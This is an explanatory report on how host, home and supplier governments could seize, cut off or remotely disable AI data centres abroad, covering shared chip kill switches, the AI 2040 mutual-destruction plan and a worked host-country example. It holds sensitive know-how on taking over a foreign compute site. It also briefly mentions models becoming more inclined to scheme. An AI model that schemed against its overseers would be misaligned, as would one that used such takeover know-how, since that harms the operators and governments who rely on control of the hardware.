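# Seizing or Disabling AI Compute Located Abroad: Host-Government Powers and Shared Kill Switches

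## What it means to seize or disable computing power in another country

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised chips that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Companies often put these sites abroad, where electricity, permits or state funding are easier to get, and this gives several governments some power over the same machines. The host country's government can send officials into the site, the government of the company's home country can give the company orders, and a government that controls chip production can refuse to supply more chips. If an agreement among these governments broke down, each could use its power against the others. Some researchers have proposed another means of pressure, a switch inside the chips whose keys several governments would share, but no such switch is known to be in operation.

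### The site and its chips

The relevant chips are accelerators, which are built for AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), and analysts commonly compare other chips with one of them, the H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, describes how data centres house and run these chips in its explainer *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large outdoor chillers release it into the air. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site power plants or both, with diesel generators in reserve. The chillers are visible from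 orbit, so a large site is hard to hide. Anyone who wants to stop it could shut off the power or cooling instead of the chips.

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas will need about $32 billion of construction and equipment and take around two years to build, according to the same explainer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The estimate is for a stylised site at US prices, so a foreign one could cost noticeably more or less. Still, a government that took the buildings but could not get the servers to work would hold the smaller part of the investment.

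Whoever loses a large stock of AI accelerators can't replace them with money alone, because new ones are scarce and buyers have to wait. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It argues that this concentration, together with the physical nature of hardware, makes chips easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A government can keep a chip out of someone's hands, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. In 2026 the tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that all three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and projects that the shortage will last through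 2027.

### Who has a hold over the machines

The subject involves four main parties. The host government rules the territory where the data centre stands. The operator is the company that runs the site or sells its computing as a cloud service, and the operator's home state is the country whose law governs that company. A supplier state controls the chips' design, manufacture, export or firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip). One country can fill two of these roles, as the United States does when an American cloud company installs American-designed chips in the Gulf.

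Foreign companies often operate a host country's data centres. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using data through the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total.

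International law gives both the host government and the company's home government a claim to jurisdiction. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil, and under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues caution that a claim of jurisdiction does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. For example, a host may have the stronger legal claim even though the only engineers who can run the cluster report to a head office overseas.

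Supplier states act mainly through export licences. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia would also require non-US "neoclouds", the newer firms that rent out AI computing, to use its software for verifying the location and ownership of chips. Export licences control future shipments but don't affect chips already running abroad.

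### Four different acts

Writing on this subject often conflates four things a government might do to a data centre abroad. They differ in who can do them and how reversible they are.

Seizure means taking physical or legal control of the site without the owner's consent. Short of an invasion, only the host government can do it, by court order, emergency decree or police action. Seizure leaves the machines intact, so the host can return them, but it can't undo any copying its officials did in the meantime. They may have copied the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are often the most valuable thing in the building. Hosts also have milder powers. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that local law may let a government compel a company to disclose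 data or alter its operations without a change of ownership.

Cutting off a service stops something that flows into or out of a property but leaves the property itself alone. A host can cut the electricity, or an operator can close a customer's account, either by its own choice or on its home state's orders. This is usually the easiest of the four acts to undo. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, and restored access after the government lifted the controls.

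Remote disabling means that someone outside the data centre stops the chips themselves, either by sending a shutdown command or by withholding a permission the chips need to keep running. In principle, whoever controls the commands or permissions can do this from anywhere, without the consent of the people in the building. Whether the chips can be restarted depends on their design. A chip that stopped only because its permission ran out could start again when it received a new one, but a chip that had damaged its own circuits could not.

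Governments have not deployed a shared kill switch of this kind. Nvidia, the dominant maker of accelerators, denies having even a private one. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published by the company, says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because a built-in off-switch would help hackers. Nvidia has good reason to reassure its foreign buyers, though the security argument does not depend on its motives. Sastry and colleagues listed remote enforcement through hardware, and control of risky training runs by several parties at once, as illustrative mechanisms, but said they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats chip licensing regimes as something governments may choose in the future.

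Legislation has so far dealt only with locating chips, which does not give anyone the means to disable them. The Chip Security Act, a bill still under consideration in the US Congress in November 2026, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, by inspection, company attestation or signals from the chip. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's mandates potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

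Destroying computing hardware is irreversible, and anyone with a missile, a drone or a saboteur on site can do it. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes broke structures and interrupted power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Brookings observes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline without reaching the chips, by disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators. An owner can replace a transformer, but replacing burnt accelerators means ordering new ones in a market that has sold out.

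The word "destroy" needs care, because destroying chips is a very different threat from disabling them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, suggests that US allies demand kill switches on American data centres, and then describes the allies as able to "destroy" those data centres if Washington cuts off their access to AI. A government whose chips have been disabled still has a reason to bargain, because the other side can turn them back on. Once the chips are destroyed, the other side loses that leverage. Anyone drafting an agreement has to specify whether it authorises disabling the chips or destroying them.

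### Why a promise is not enough

Governments would hardly need such threats if they could trust each other's promises. They face a commitment problem, in which a party would gain today from making a believable promise but will have reason to break it later, and the other side can foresee this.

One half of the problem is that a host government gains power over a foreign investor once a site is built, as has long been true of mines and pipelines. The host offers tax relief, quick permits and grid access to attract the investor, who cannot move the buildings afterwards. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that advises investors, warns that a host may change its tax, energy, data or national-security rules once the capital is committed. The firm thinks those financing AI sites have mostly overlooked this risk. Brookings argues that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the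 hosts would gain leverage over US decisions that they could use in a diplomatic dispute. The cost of relocating would make that leverage hard to escape.

The other half is specific to AI. A host may give land and power, or an ally may give chips, in return for continued access to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The host has largely done its part once the site opens, but the investor must keep providing access for years, during which its position may change radically. Forethought raises this worry about the United States and "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Once the United States had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, it might be strong enough to dominate without its allies' support, and would then have little reason to keep giving them access.

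That scenario is a conjecture, and Forethought presents an extreme version in which the United States produces 99% of world output. The argument requires only that the stronger partner build enough capacity at home to do without the host's site. It would then have less reason to honour the deal, and the host would have less power to punish it for breaking the deal. The host's promise is therefore weakest in the first years after construction, when the investor has paid for everything and has few alternatives, and the investor's promise is weakest later.

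### A threat that runs both ways

The host can threaten to seize the site because it controls the building, but other parties can also threaten the host. If the host seizes the site, the operator can withdraw its staff and close the host's accounts, the operator's home state can forbid it to return, and a supplier state can refuse spare parts. A kill switch would give more leverage to whichever side held the keys. A government with a key can use it to punish a partner for breaking a promise, but also to demand better terms from a partner that has kept its word.

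The most elaborate proposal deliberately leaves each country's computing power vulnerable to the other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, imagines a deal between the United States and China to slow the arrival of superintelligence. According to the summary that accompanies 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal collapsed, the computing capacity built under it would be lost, through means that include kill switches held by the rival. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique, describes the arrangement in detail. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United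 States. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. Threats against data centres might also support other bargains.

### Keys, signatures and shared control

A chip that waits for a "continue" message must verify that the message is genuine, and digital signatures are a standard way to do this. The sender uses a secret key, a very long number that only the sender knows, to produce a signature, which is a short code attached to a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key, which need not be secret, can check that the sender signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, without learning the secret key. A chip that stores the right public keys could therefore verify an order from a government on the other side of the world.

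If one government controlled the kill switch, it could shut down everyone else's chips. An n-out-of-m rule spreads that power by requiring at least n of the m keyholders to sign an order before a chip accepts it. Under a three-out-of-five rule, two governments could not issue an order on their own, but three could do so even if the other two had lost their keys or refused to take part. Who can block whom depends on the numbers chosen and on whether signatures are needed to stop the chips or to keep them running.

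### The example of country H

The calculations and choices that follow are based on one invented case. Country H hosts a data centre with 100,000 accelerators. A company from country S runs it, and in return for the site, H has guaranteed access to the company's best models. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Five governments may hold keys to the chips.

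Together the chips deliver 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a leading mid-2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The cluster in H could do that much work in about 145 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a mid-2025 price of around $500,000 for sixteen H100s, which would make the chips alone worth some $3 billion. At 72 to a rack, the chips would fill about 1,400 racks.

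The site is an enormous asset for H but a modest one for S. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. The site in H holds less than 1% of that total, while the 13 large American data centres in the same database held about 2.5 million. H could cost the company billions of dollars by seizing the site, but the seizure could not by itself stop S from pulling ahead.

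## Deciding what bargain the threat is meant to enforce

Whoever designs a power to seize or disable AI compute must first decide which promise it should protect, because that determines who must hold the power and how quickly it must work. Country H, in the example above, wants the company from country S to keep supplying its best models. It could spend months establishing that it had lost access, and the site would still be worth taking. A government that fears a rival's AI research wants the rival to keep a promise to hold back. If the rival secretly broke that promise, the government might have only days to respond. It would also need power over most of the rival's chips, since stopping one site of 100,000 accelerators would hardly slow a large country.

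Researchers have worked out three such bargains in theory: a slowdown between rivals, an exchange of chips for AI access, and a veto that several blocs hold over one another. Trading a host's land and electricity for AI access is simpler and closer to deals that governments already make.

### A slowdown between rivals

The most detailed of these bargains is the US–China slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the project's launch post.

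*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario in which the United States proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each side sends inspectors to the other's sites, and both pause all new training runs. Existing models keep running, but each side fits the other's data centres with devices that check for forbidden training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute, and most of the world has joined. Research restarts in 2030 under common rules. The parties stop raising AI's capabilities in 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field, and resume in 2040. Five of the authors put the chance that this plan happens between 3% and 15%.

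Each government promises to keep its companies from starting an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at full speed. It also promises to make nearly all AI research public so that others can check. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, told 80,000 Hours that the deal could collapse if one side openly raced ahead and ignored every protest, if one side stopped letting others see its research, or if the two fell out over something unrelated, such as Taiwan.

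The threat exists because compute keeps growing during the slowdown. If the deal failed after several years, both sides would race with far more chips than they had when they signed. Destroying the data centres built since then would return them to roughly where they started. In an interview with Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo called this a fail-safe and said the plan could go ahead without it, but at greater risk.

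The other government would have to detect a breach, decide what to do and carry it out before fully automated AI research led to superintelligence, and that time shrinks as compute accumulates. Kokotajlo's rough guess in that interview was that ten times more compute makes AI research about three times faster. Forethought uses a factor of five, which it attributes to the same project, and estimates that compute will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A 100-fold increase is two factors of ten, so if the step to superintelligence would have taken a year with the chips of 2030, by 2033 it would take 365/3² days, or about six weeks, on Kokotajlo's guess, and 365/5² days, or about two weeks, on the higher one. By 2040 it would take between 14 hours and four and a half days. Nobody knows the true factor, and small changes in it greatly change these estimates.

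Kokotajlo would combine the rival's "continue" codes with the sites in Mongolia and Canada. He calls the siting the dumb approach, but includes it for politicians who suspect somebody could hack the codes. He also thinks seizing a site in a third country is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

Accounts of the siting plan differ on who would destroy the chips. Forethought describes the rival destroying them, while Kokotajlo expects the rival's forces to move in and the owners to destroy their own chips before those forces arrive. The difference matters for designing the deal. In Kokotajlo's version, owners who hesitated would hand a working data centre to the country they were racing against, so the deal would transfer the compute it was meant to remove.

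Carrying out the threat would leave China much further behind the United States. Under the plan, countries store as much compute as they held before the deal, and the threat does not reach this stored compute. Forethought gives the plan's projected shares of compute for 2040 as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else, and their shares of the stored chips as 80%, 8% and 12% respectively. China would therefore go from having a little over half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The destruction would also have to extend to chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, or the party that broke the deal could soon replace what it had lost. Plan A puts both in special zones that the rival could easily destroy. Forethought points out that by then they would make up most of the physical economy.

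### What the host countries get, and what they could do

Kokotajlo acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that a foreign country hosting the data centres could destroy them too, so building there is a large concession to it. He thinks Mongolia might also ask for a view into the data centres or for part ownership, and that if Canada refused, some other country would accept.

The scenario expects the host to take a side. In Hamamoto's account, the United States and Canada would seize the Chinese sites together. But the hosts would have little say in the timing. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself here, describes the other countries as observers with barely a vote. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they agree to follow the rules and receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Friedman objects in *AI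 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations without accounting for their sovereignty.

Friedman has a point. The physical half of the scheme would fail if Canada kept American forces out, and Canada could trigger it unintentionally by seizing the Chinese sites in a dispute of its own. An agreement of this kind would need the host's signature and a list of what the host must and must not do during a dispute between the two principals.

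A third AI power makes it even harder to decide where to put data centres. Forethought considers a Europe that has caught up with the leaders. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own. The United States would have to trust China to do its part, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

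The parties could avoid some of this by making a different promise. Forethought suggests that they stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, any party that wanted to race would first have to spend time building more compute, and there would be no large stock of new machines to destroy. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative but still leans towards his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because plentiful compute would let developers use methods that are safer but less efficient. Governments that chose the software route would need a much smaller threat, though they would have fewer chips for economic use in the meantime.

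### Chips in exchange for access

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has proposed a bargain in which middle powers such as Japan and Taiwan keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in exchange for continuing to receive frontier AI from it.

These countries can already punish a breach by selling the chips and equipment to China. Davidson recommends preparing for that, though he admits that it is far outside what politicians would now consider. But an embargo affects only future deliveries, so it might come too late to matter once American data centres held enough chips to produce superintelligence. The kill switch he proposes would work on chips already delivered, allowing the allies to destroy US data centres if Washington withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and mentions a related option, putting the data centres somewhere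 easy to attack, such as space.

Davidson places this demand late, after governments have recognized what advanced AI means for their power. But the allies can obtain kill switches most easily while the United States still depends on their chips, and that dependence may have weakened by the time they are alarmed enough to insist on the switches. If the switches have to be inside the chips, the allies would also need to reach an agreement before those chips leave the factory.

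The threat in this bargain is mostly against the United States, which accepts a switch on its machines and gets none in return, although it could still cut its allies off from its AI. Under Plan A, each side puts its own data centres at risk, and each can hurt the other. To sign this bargain, the United States would have to value the chips very highly or expect never to break its promise.

### A veto for every bloc

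Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a set of designs for building agreed rules into AI chips. A 2025 paper on their international uses describes a mutual veto between blocs of countries. The chips would need operating licences that expire, and a bloc that objected to what another was doing could disable much of the other's compute by refusing to renew them.

A bloc could stop the others' machines, reopen talks and then renew the licences, so using this power need not be final. It could also start by stopping only a small part of the machines. By contrast, Plan A's threat, as Kokotajlo describes it, is a single act that wrecks both economies.

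A bloc can use its veto without proving that anyone has broken a promise, so it can act quickly against a real danger but can also easily use the veto for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each bloc had a 2% chance in any year of refusing licences over an unrelated quarrel. The chance of at least one such refusal in a decade would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, with two blocs and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, with five. The real chances would not be independent or equal, but each added veto makes a needless shutdown more likely. Governments can reduce that risk by requiring several signatures for a refusal, but then they can no longer be sure that any one of them could stop the others alone.

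### Land and power in exchange for access

Country H's bargain needs no special chips, because H would send in its officials if it lost access. Davidson recommends that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, though he does not propose seizure as the remedy for losing that access.

Roughly similar deals exist in the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that pair Gulf money with American technology and expertise. The agreements vary considerably in how much operational control the American side keeps and how much sovereignty the host has over the projects. A host that has left day-to-day control to the Americans starts from a weaker position if it wants to take the site.

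Seizure is also a poor way to protect a promise of access to models, because taking the building would almost certainly end whatever access H had left. The loss also might not fall on whoever broke the promise. If the government of S forbade the company to serve H, the company would lose billions of dollars for obeying its own law. Davidson notes that AI companies gain from building abroad because it gives them more bargaining power with the US government, so H might be punishing the one party in S that had wanted to keep the deal. H should therefore try to get a promise from S itself as well as from the company.

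The table sets the four bargains side by side.

| Bargain | Promise | Trigger | Means | After use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China slowdown (Plan A) | No intelligence explosion; research open to view | An open race, lost transparency or a wider conflict | Kill switches held by the rival; new sites in third countries | Chips built since the deal are gone; stored older chips remain | Each government for itself |
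| Chips for access (Davidson) | Allies supply chips; the United States supplies frontier AI | The United States withdraws access | Allies' kill switches on US data centres | US data centres destroyed | The allies, by a rule still to be written |
| Mutual veto | Limits the blocs set for one another | A bloc objects to another's conduct | Refusal of operating licences | Chips idle until licences resume | Each bloc for itself |
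| Land and power for access (country H) | Host supplies the site; company supplies its best models | Access ends | Seizure | Host holds the site; access probably over | The host |

### The missing procedure for settling disputes

In three of the four bargains, the party that carries out the threat also judges whether the other side has misbehaved, and in the fourth, no one has yet specified how the judges would vote. This gap has drawn a detailed objection to Plan A.

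*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the scenario, argues that Plan A contains only half of an agreement because it explains at length how each side would see and could destroy the other's compute, but gives no procedure for deciding which uses of that compute to forbid. Its main evidence is an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while people are using it. The technique could be worth a fortune, but it would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before its release. Chinese regulators see no problem and American ones want a ban. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. More generally, in the scenario a practice disappears everywhere when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

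The critic replies that states usually sign agreements to avoid contests of power. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, for example, is supposed to produce outcomes that differ from what power alone would dictate. A government that is about to give its greatest rival the ability to cripple its economy will want to know how disagreements will be handled before either side uses the switch. The critic also doubts that the lack of a procedure for this is an oversight, because two parties cannot outvote each other and neither Washington nor Beijing would gladly give a third country the deciding vote.

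Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that he still thought they had chosen well. He said the team would adopt an institution that worked better than bargaining between great powers if the critic could design one. In the meantime, he argued, openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present, even if governments had to improvise case by case.

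The plan may be better than the status quo and still be one that no government would sign, which was the critic's objection. At present, a leader faces a vague risk that some future AI will overwhelm the country. By joining, the leader would accept a definite risk, since a rival could use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI. China might calculate that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and that it would gain from wrecking both countries' chips. By Forethought's figures, however, the destruction would leave China much further behind the United States in compute. Which effect is larger would depend on how much each economy relied on AI at the time, and neither government could be sure of the other's estimate.

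The rejoinder's other argument is that deterrence in AI may lack the clear signal that nuclear deterrence benefits from. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and both sides know it, but a dangerous step in AI research might show up only as a disagreement among experts.

Kokotajlo gave more detail on procedure to 80,000 Hours, saying he pictures something more like the Allied staffs in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials from both governments in constant contact, than a treaty that the parties sign and take home. Minor disputes would go through ordinary diplomacy, with tariffs or export controls as the penalty. The losses from destroying compute would be so large that a government would do it only to prevent something it feared more. On this view, the lack of a written threshold does little harm, because those losses would already deter governments from destroying compute over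 lesser disputes.

This works tolerably well for trivial disputes and obvious emergencies, but much less well for cases in between. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post imagined such a case. An Indian company publishes a paper on a training dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics feel that the model has also become more capable, although the standard benchmarks do not show it. By the time American officials have raised the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, researchers find faint signs that models trained this way are more inclined to scheme. No single step would justify destroying a data centre, but by the end everybody has the technique. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

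Even deterrence without a treaty seems to need some agreed steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. It also calls for clearly communicated escalation ladders, so that each side knows which response follows which provocation. Plan A could adopt such a ladder without solving the harder problem of who votes. The parties might agree in advance who inspects a suspicious project, how long its government has to explain it, and which smaller penalties come before the large one. With operating licences, a smaller penalty could be shutting down a tenth of the machines for a week.

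These steps take time, and by the late 2030s the parties might have only hours. Forethought suggests handing the decision from people to highly reliable AI systems as compute accumulates, and letting those systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. This would shorten the delay, and it would also require the governments to write down exactly what counts as a violation, which Plan A leaves presidents to settle by telephone.

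### Defining a broken promise about access

Promises of access are hard to judge when it is unclear what the customer was owed, though a customer can at least tell whether a model answers. Davidson uses two standards without choosing between them. In one place he wants allies to have the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. In another he says they should turn to China if they do not get enough AI for their national security.

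The first standard is relative, so an outside auditor could check it by comparing the models, prices and release dates that customers in Japan and the United States receive. The second depends on each ally's own view of its needs, and those needs will rise as its neighbours' AI improves, so an ally could claim a breach even if American policy had not changed. For a threat as severe as destroying data centres, the relative standard is much safer to write down.

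Even if an access agreement gave foreign customers the same models as the American public, they could still fall far behind, because a company may keep its strongest model for its own staff. Plan A calls for governments to limit the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they release. An access agreement would need a similar clause to be worth much in the years when it mattered most.

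The allies would also have to decide whether cutting off one of them counts as a breach. If Washington cut off Britain but not Japan and South Korea, those two could support a shutdown and probably lose their own access, or stay quiet and keep it. A US government that wanted to leave the bargain could do so one ally at a time. The allies could guard against this by agreeing beforehand to treat a breach against any of them as a breach against all, though each would still have to honour that agreement when its own access was safe.

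Country H faces these questions with fewer resources and no partners. It can test any clause it drafts against the episode of June 2026, when a US directive against foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. If the clause promised H equal treatment with customers in S, the directive would have breached it, but the suspension might not have, since Americans lost the models too. If the clause promised uninterrupted service, the company would have been in breach through no choice of its own. H would do better to write separate terms for the two cases, with a grace period for interruptions that affect everyone and a quicker remedy for orders that single out foreigners. It should also settle who applies those terms, because if H alone judges its own complaints, investors will value the site as though H could seize it at will.

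## Finding out who can stop a data centre, and what a host could still run after taking it

Before country H threatens to seize a data centre on its soil, it needs to know what would still work afterwards. The site needs land and electricity, network links, the operator's accounts and staff, firmware and spare parts for the chips, and trained models to run on them. Different parties control these, so H should find out who could withdraw each one, how fast, and whether H could replace it. The company and the government of S have reason to make the same assessment, to learn how much they could limit H's use of the site by withdrawing.

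### Land, power and doors

H controls this layer almost completely. Its police can enter the building, and its grid company can cut the supply in minutes. The 1,400 racks draw about 140 megawatts, excluding cooling. Diesel generators could power the site during an outage only while fuel trucks kept arriving, and H could stop the trucks at the gate.

If the site buys its power from the national grid, H does not need to replace the supply. It should still check for exceptions, such as an on-site power plant that a foreign firm owns and services, or a grid that imports much of its electricity from a neighbour that would side with S.

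Taking over a site to use it requires more care than shutting it down. If H cut the power and later restored it, the contents of the chips' memory would be lost, and the servers would have to restart through a process that the company designed and may be able to block. H's officials would therefore want to keep the electricity and coolant flowing while they took over.

### Network links

The cables into the building carry both the customers' traffic and the company's commands to its machines. H licenses the telecoms carriers and can order them to disconnect the site within hours. It could probably reconnect the site to domestic users within weeks, but serving anyone abroad would require foreign carriers to cooperate.

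The company can control the site until it is disconnected, so engineers abroad could lock or erase the servers after the police arrive. H could prevent this by cutting the links first, but many cloud services would soon fail because they regularly contact systems elsewhere to check users' identities and fetch encryption keys. How soon they fail depends on their design. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run with no outside connection, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), an article on Washington's power over foreign users of American technology.

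A satellite link would only change which foreign company H depended on. Chavez points out that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without an order from the US government.

### The operator's accounts and staff

The operator controls the administrator passwords and the software that assigns work to the chips, and it employs the people who know how the site runs. It can revoke accounts in minutes and recall foreign staff in days.

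In many countries that operator is American, as Richardson and colleagues found in a study of 775 sovereign computing projects. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about such projects in each of 193 countries, and found projects in 123 of them. They then read the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and recorded 26 variables for each project. The projects were worth $360 billion in total, and companies the researchers could confirm as domestic ran only 11% of that.

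The true domestic share could be much higher, because the researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value. Some of these projects were only plans and may not have had an operator yet. The data also predate the largest Gulf campuses, and China publishes little about its sites.

Another difficulty is that the study counts a company as an operator if it either runs the facility or sells cloud services. Its list of known operators therefore includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for customers' own servers, as well as Amazon and Microsoft. A company like Equinix can turn off the electricity but has no passwords for its customers' machines. A government using the dataset to judge its own exposure would have to look up which kind of operator each of its data centres has.

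Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They start with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, then add the 48% of the rest, by value, that US companies run, which gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%. Among projects with a known operator, US companies ran about 75% by value. If the same share held for projects with unidentified operators, the total would be 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75, or about 89%. Counting Chinese projects missing from the data would lower the total. These calculations use investment as a measure of computing capacity, although construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

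H and S can both have a valid legal claim on the company, H under the territorial principle and S under the nationality principle. H can arrest local staff and seize local buildings. S can't send its police into H, but it can fine the company at home, where it has its headquarters and most of its assets. A company given conflicting orders will probably obey the government that can hurt it more, which is S for a large cloud company with one site in H.

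### Cutting off a service and demanding data

A home state can use its power over an operator in two ways, which European debates often conflate. It can cut off access or updates that a system needs, or it can make a company hand over data it holds abroad. Chavez calls the first power the kill switch and the second the long arm.

In the United States the two powers rest on different laws. Sanctions and export controls allow the government to forbid a company to serve a person, a country or a class of users. The CLOUD Act allows it to demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the servers are, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows it to require a provider's secret help in surveilling foreigners abroad. (Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, though collection under existing certifications continues into 2027.)

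The International Criminal Court has faced the first power. After Washington sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, reports said that he had lost access to a Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. The company later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

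The defences against the two powers differ as well. If a customer encrypts its stored files and keeps the key, a provider that receives a demand for data can hand over only scrambled files, but the encryption does not keep the service running. Similarly, if H seized the site and cut the links, the company could no longer reach data stored only there, so an order from S to produce that data would fail, but an order to stop serving H would still work.

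American providers sell "sovereign clouds" to customers who worry about being cut off. EU residents run Amazon's European version, and Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Chavez thinks these arrangements can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but can't prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

With a copy of the code, local engineers could keep the site's software running after the company left. But the Swiss copy is meant for a case in which Washington forces Microsoft out, and a company would be very unlikely to offer the same help to a government that had just taken its building. Without a copy, H would have to wipe the machines and install free software such as Linux. Even that might mean replacing or reprogramming parts on thousands of machines, because large cloud companies often fit their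 servers with security chips that check start-up software. H should assume the work would take months, unless it already has engineers who have worked on a large cluster.

### Firmware, drivers and spare parts

If Nvidia's denial of any kill switch is accurate, its chips do not need the company's permission to run, though chip-level licences would change that. The firmware and drivers already on the machines would keep working after a seizure. H would lose updates, including fixes for newly found security holes. It could not simply write its own firmware, because the chips check for Nvidia's signature.

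In at least one well-known case, thieves found that the machines they had taken no longer worked. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, but when the new holders tried to use the combine harvesters, they had been locked remotely. CNN's source, a local businessman, said the holders seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could make money from the machines as spare parts anyway.

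Chipmaking equipment may have a similar lock. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, could remotely disable the ones in Taiwan if China invaded, though nobody has had to test this.

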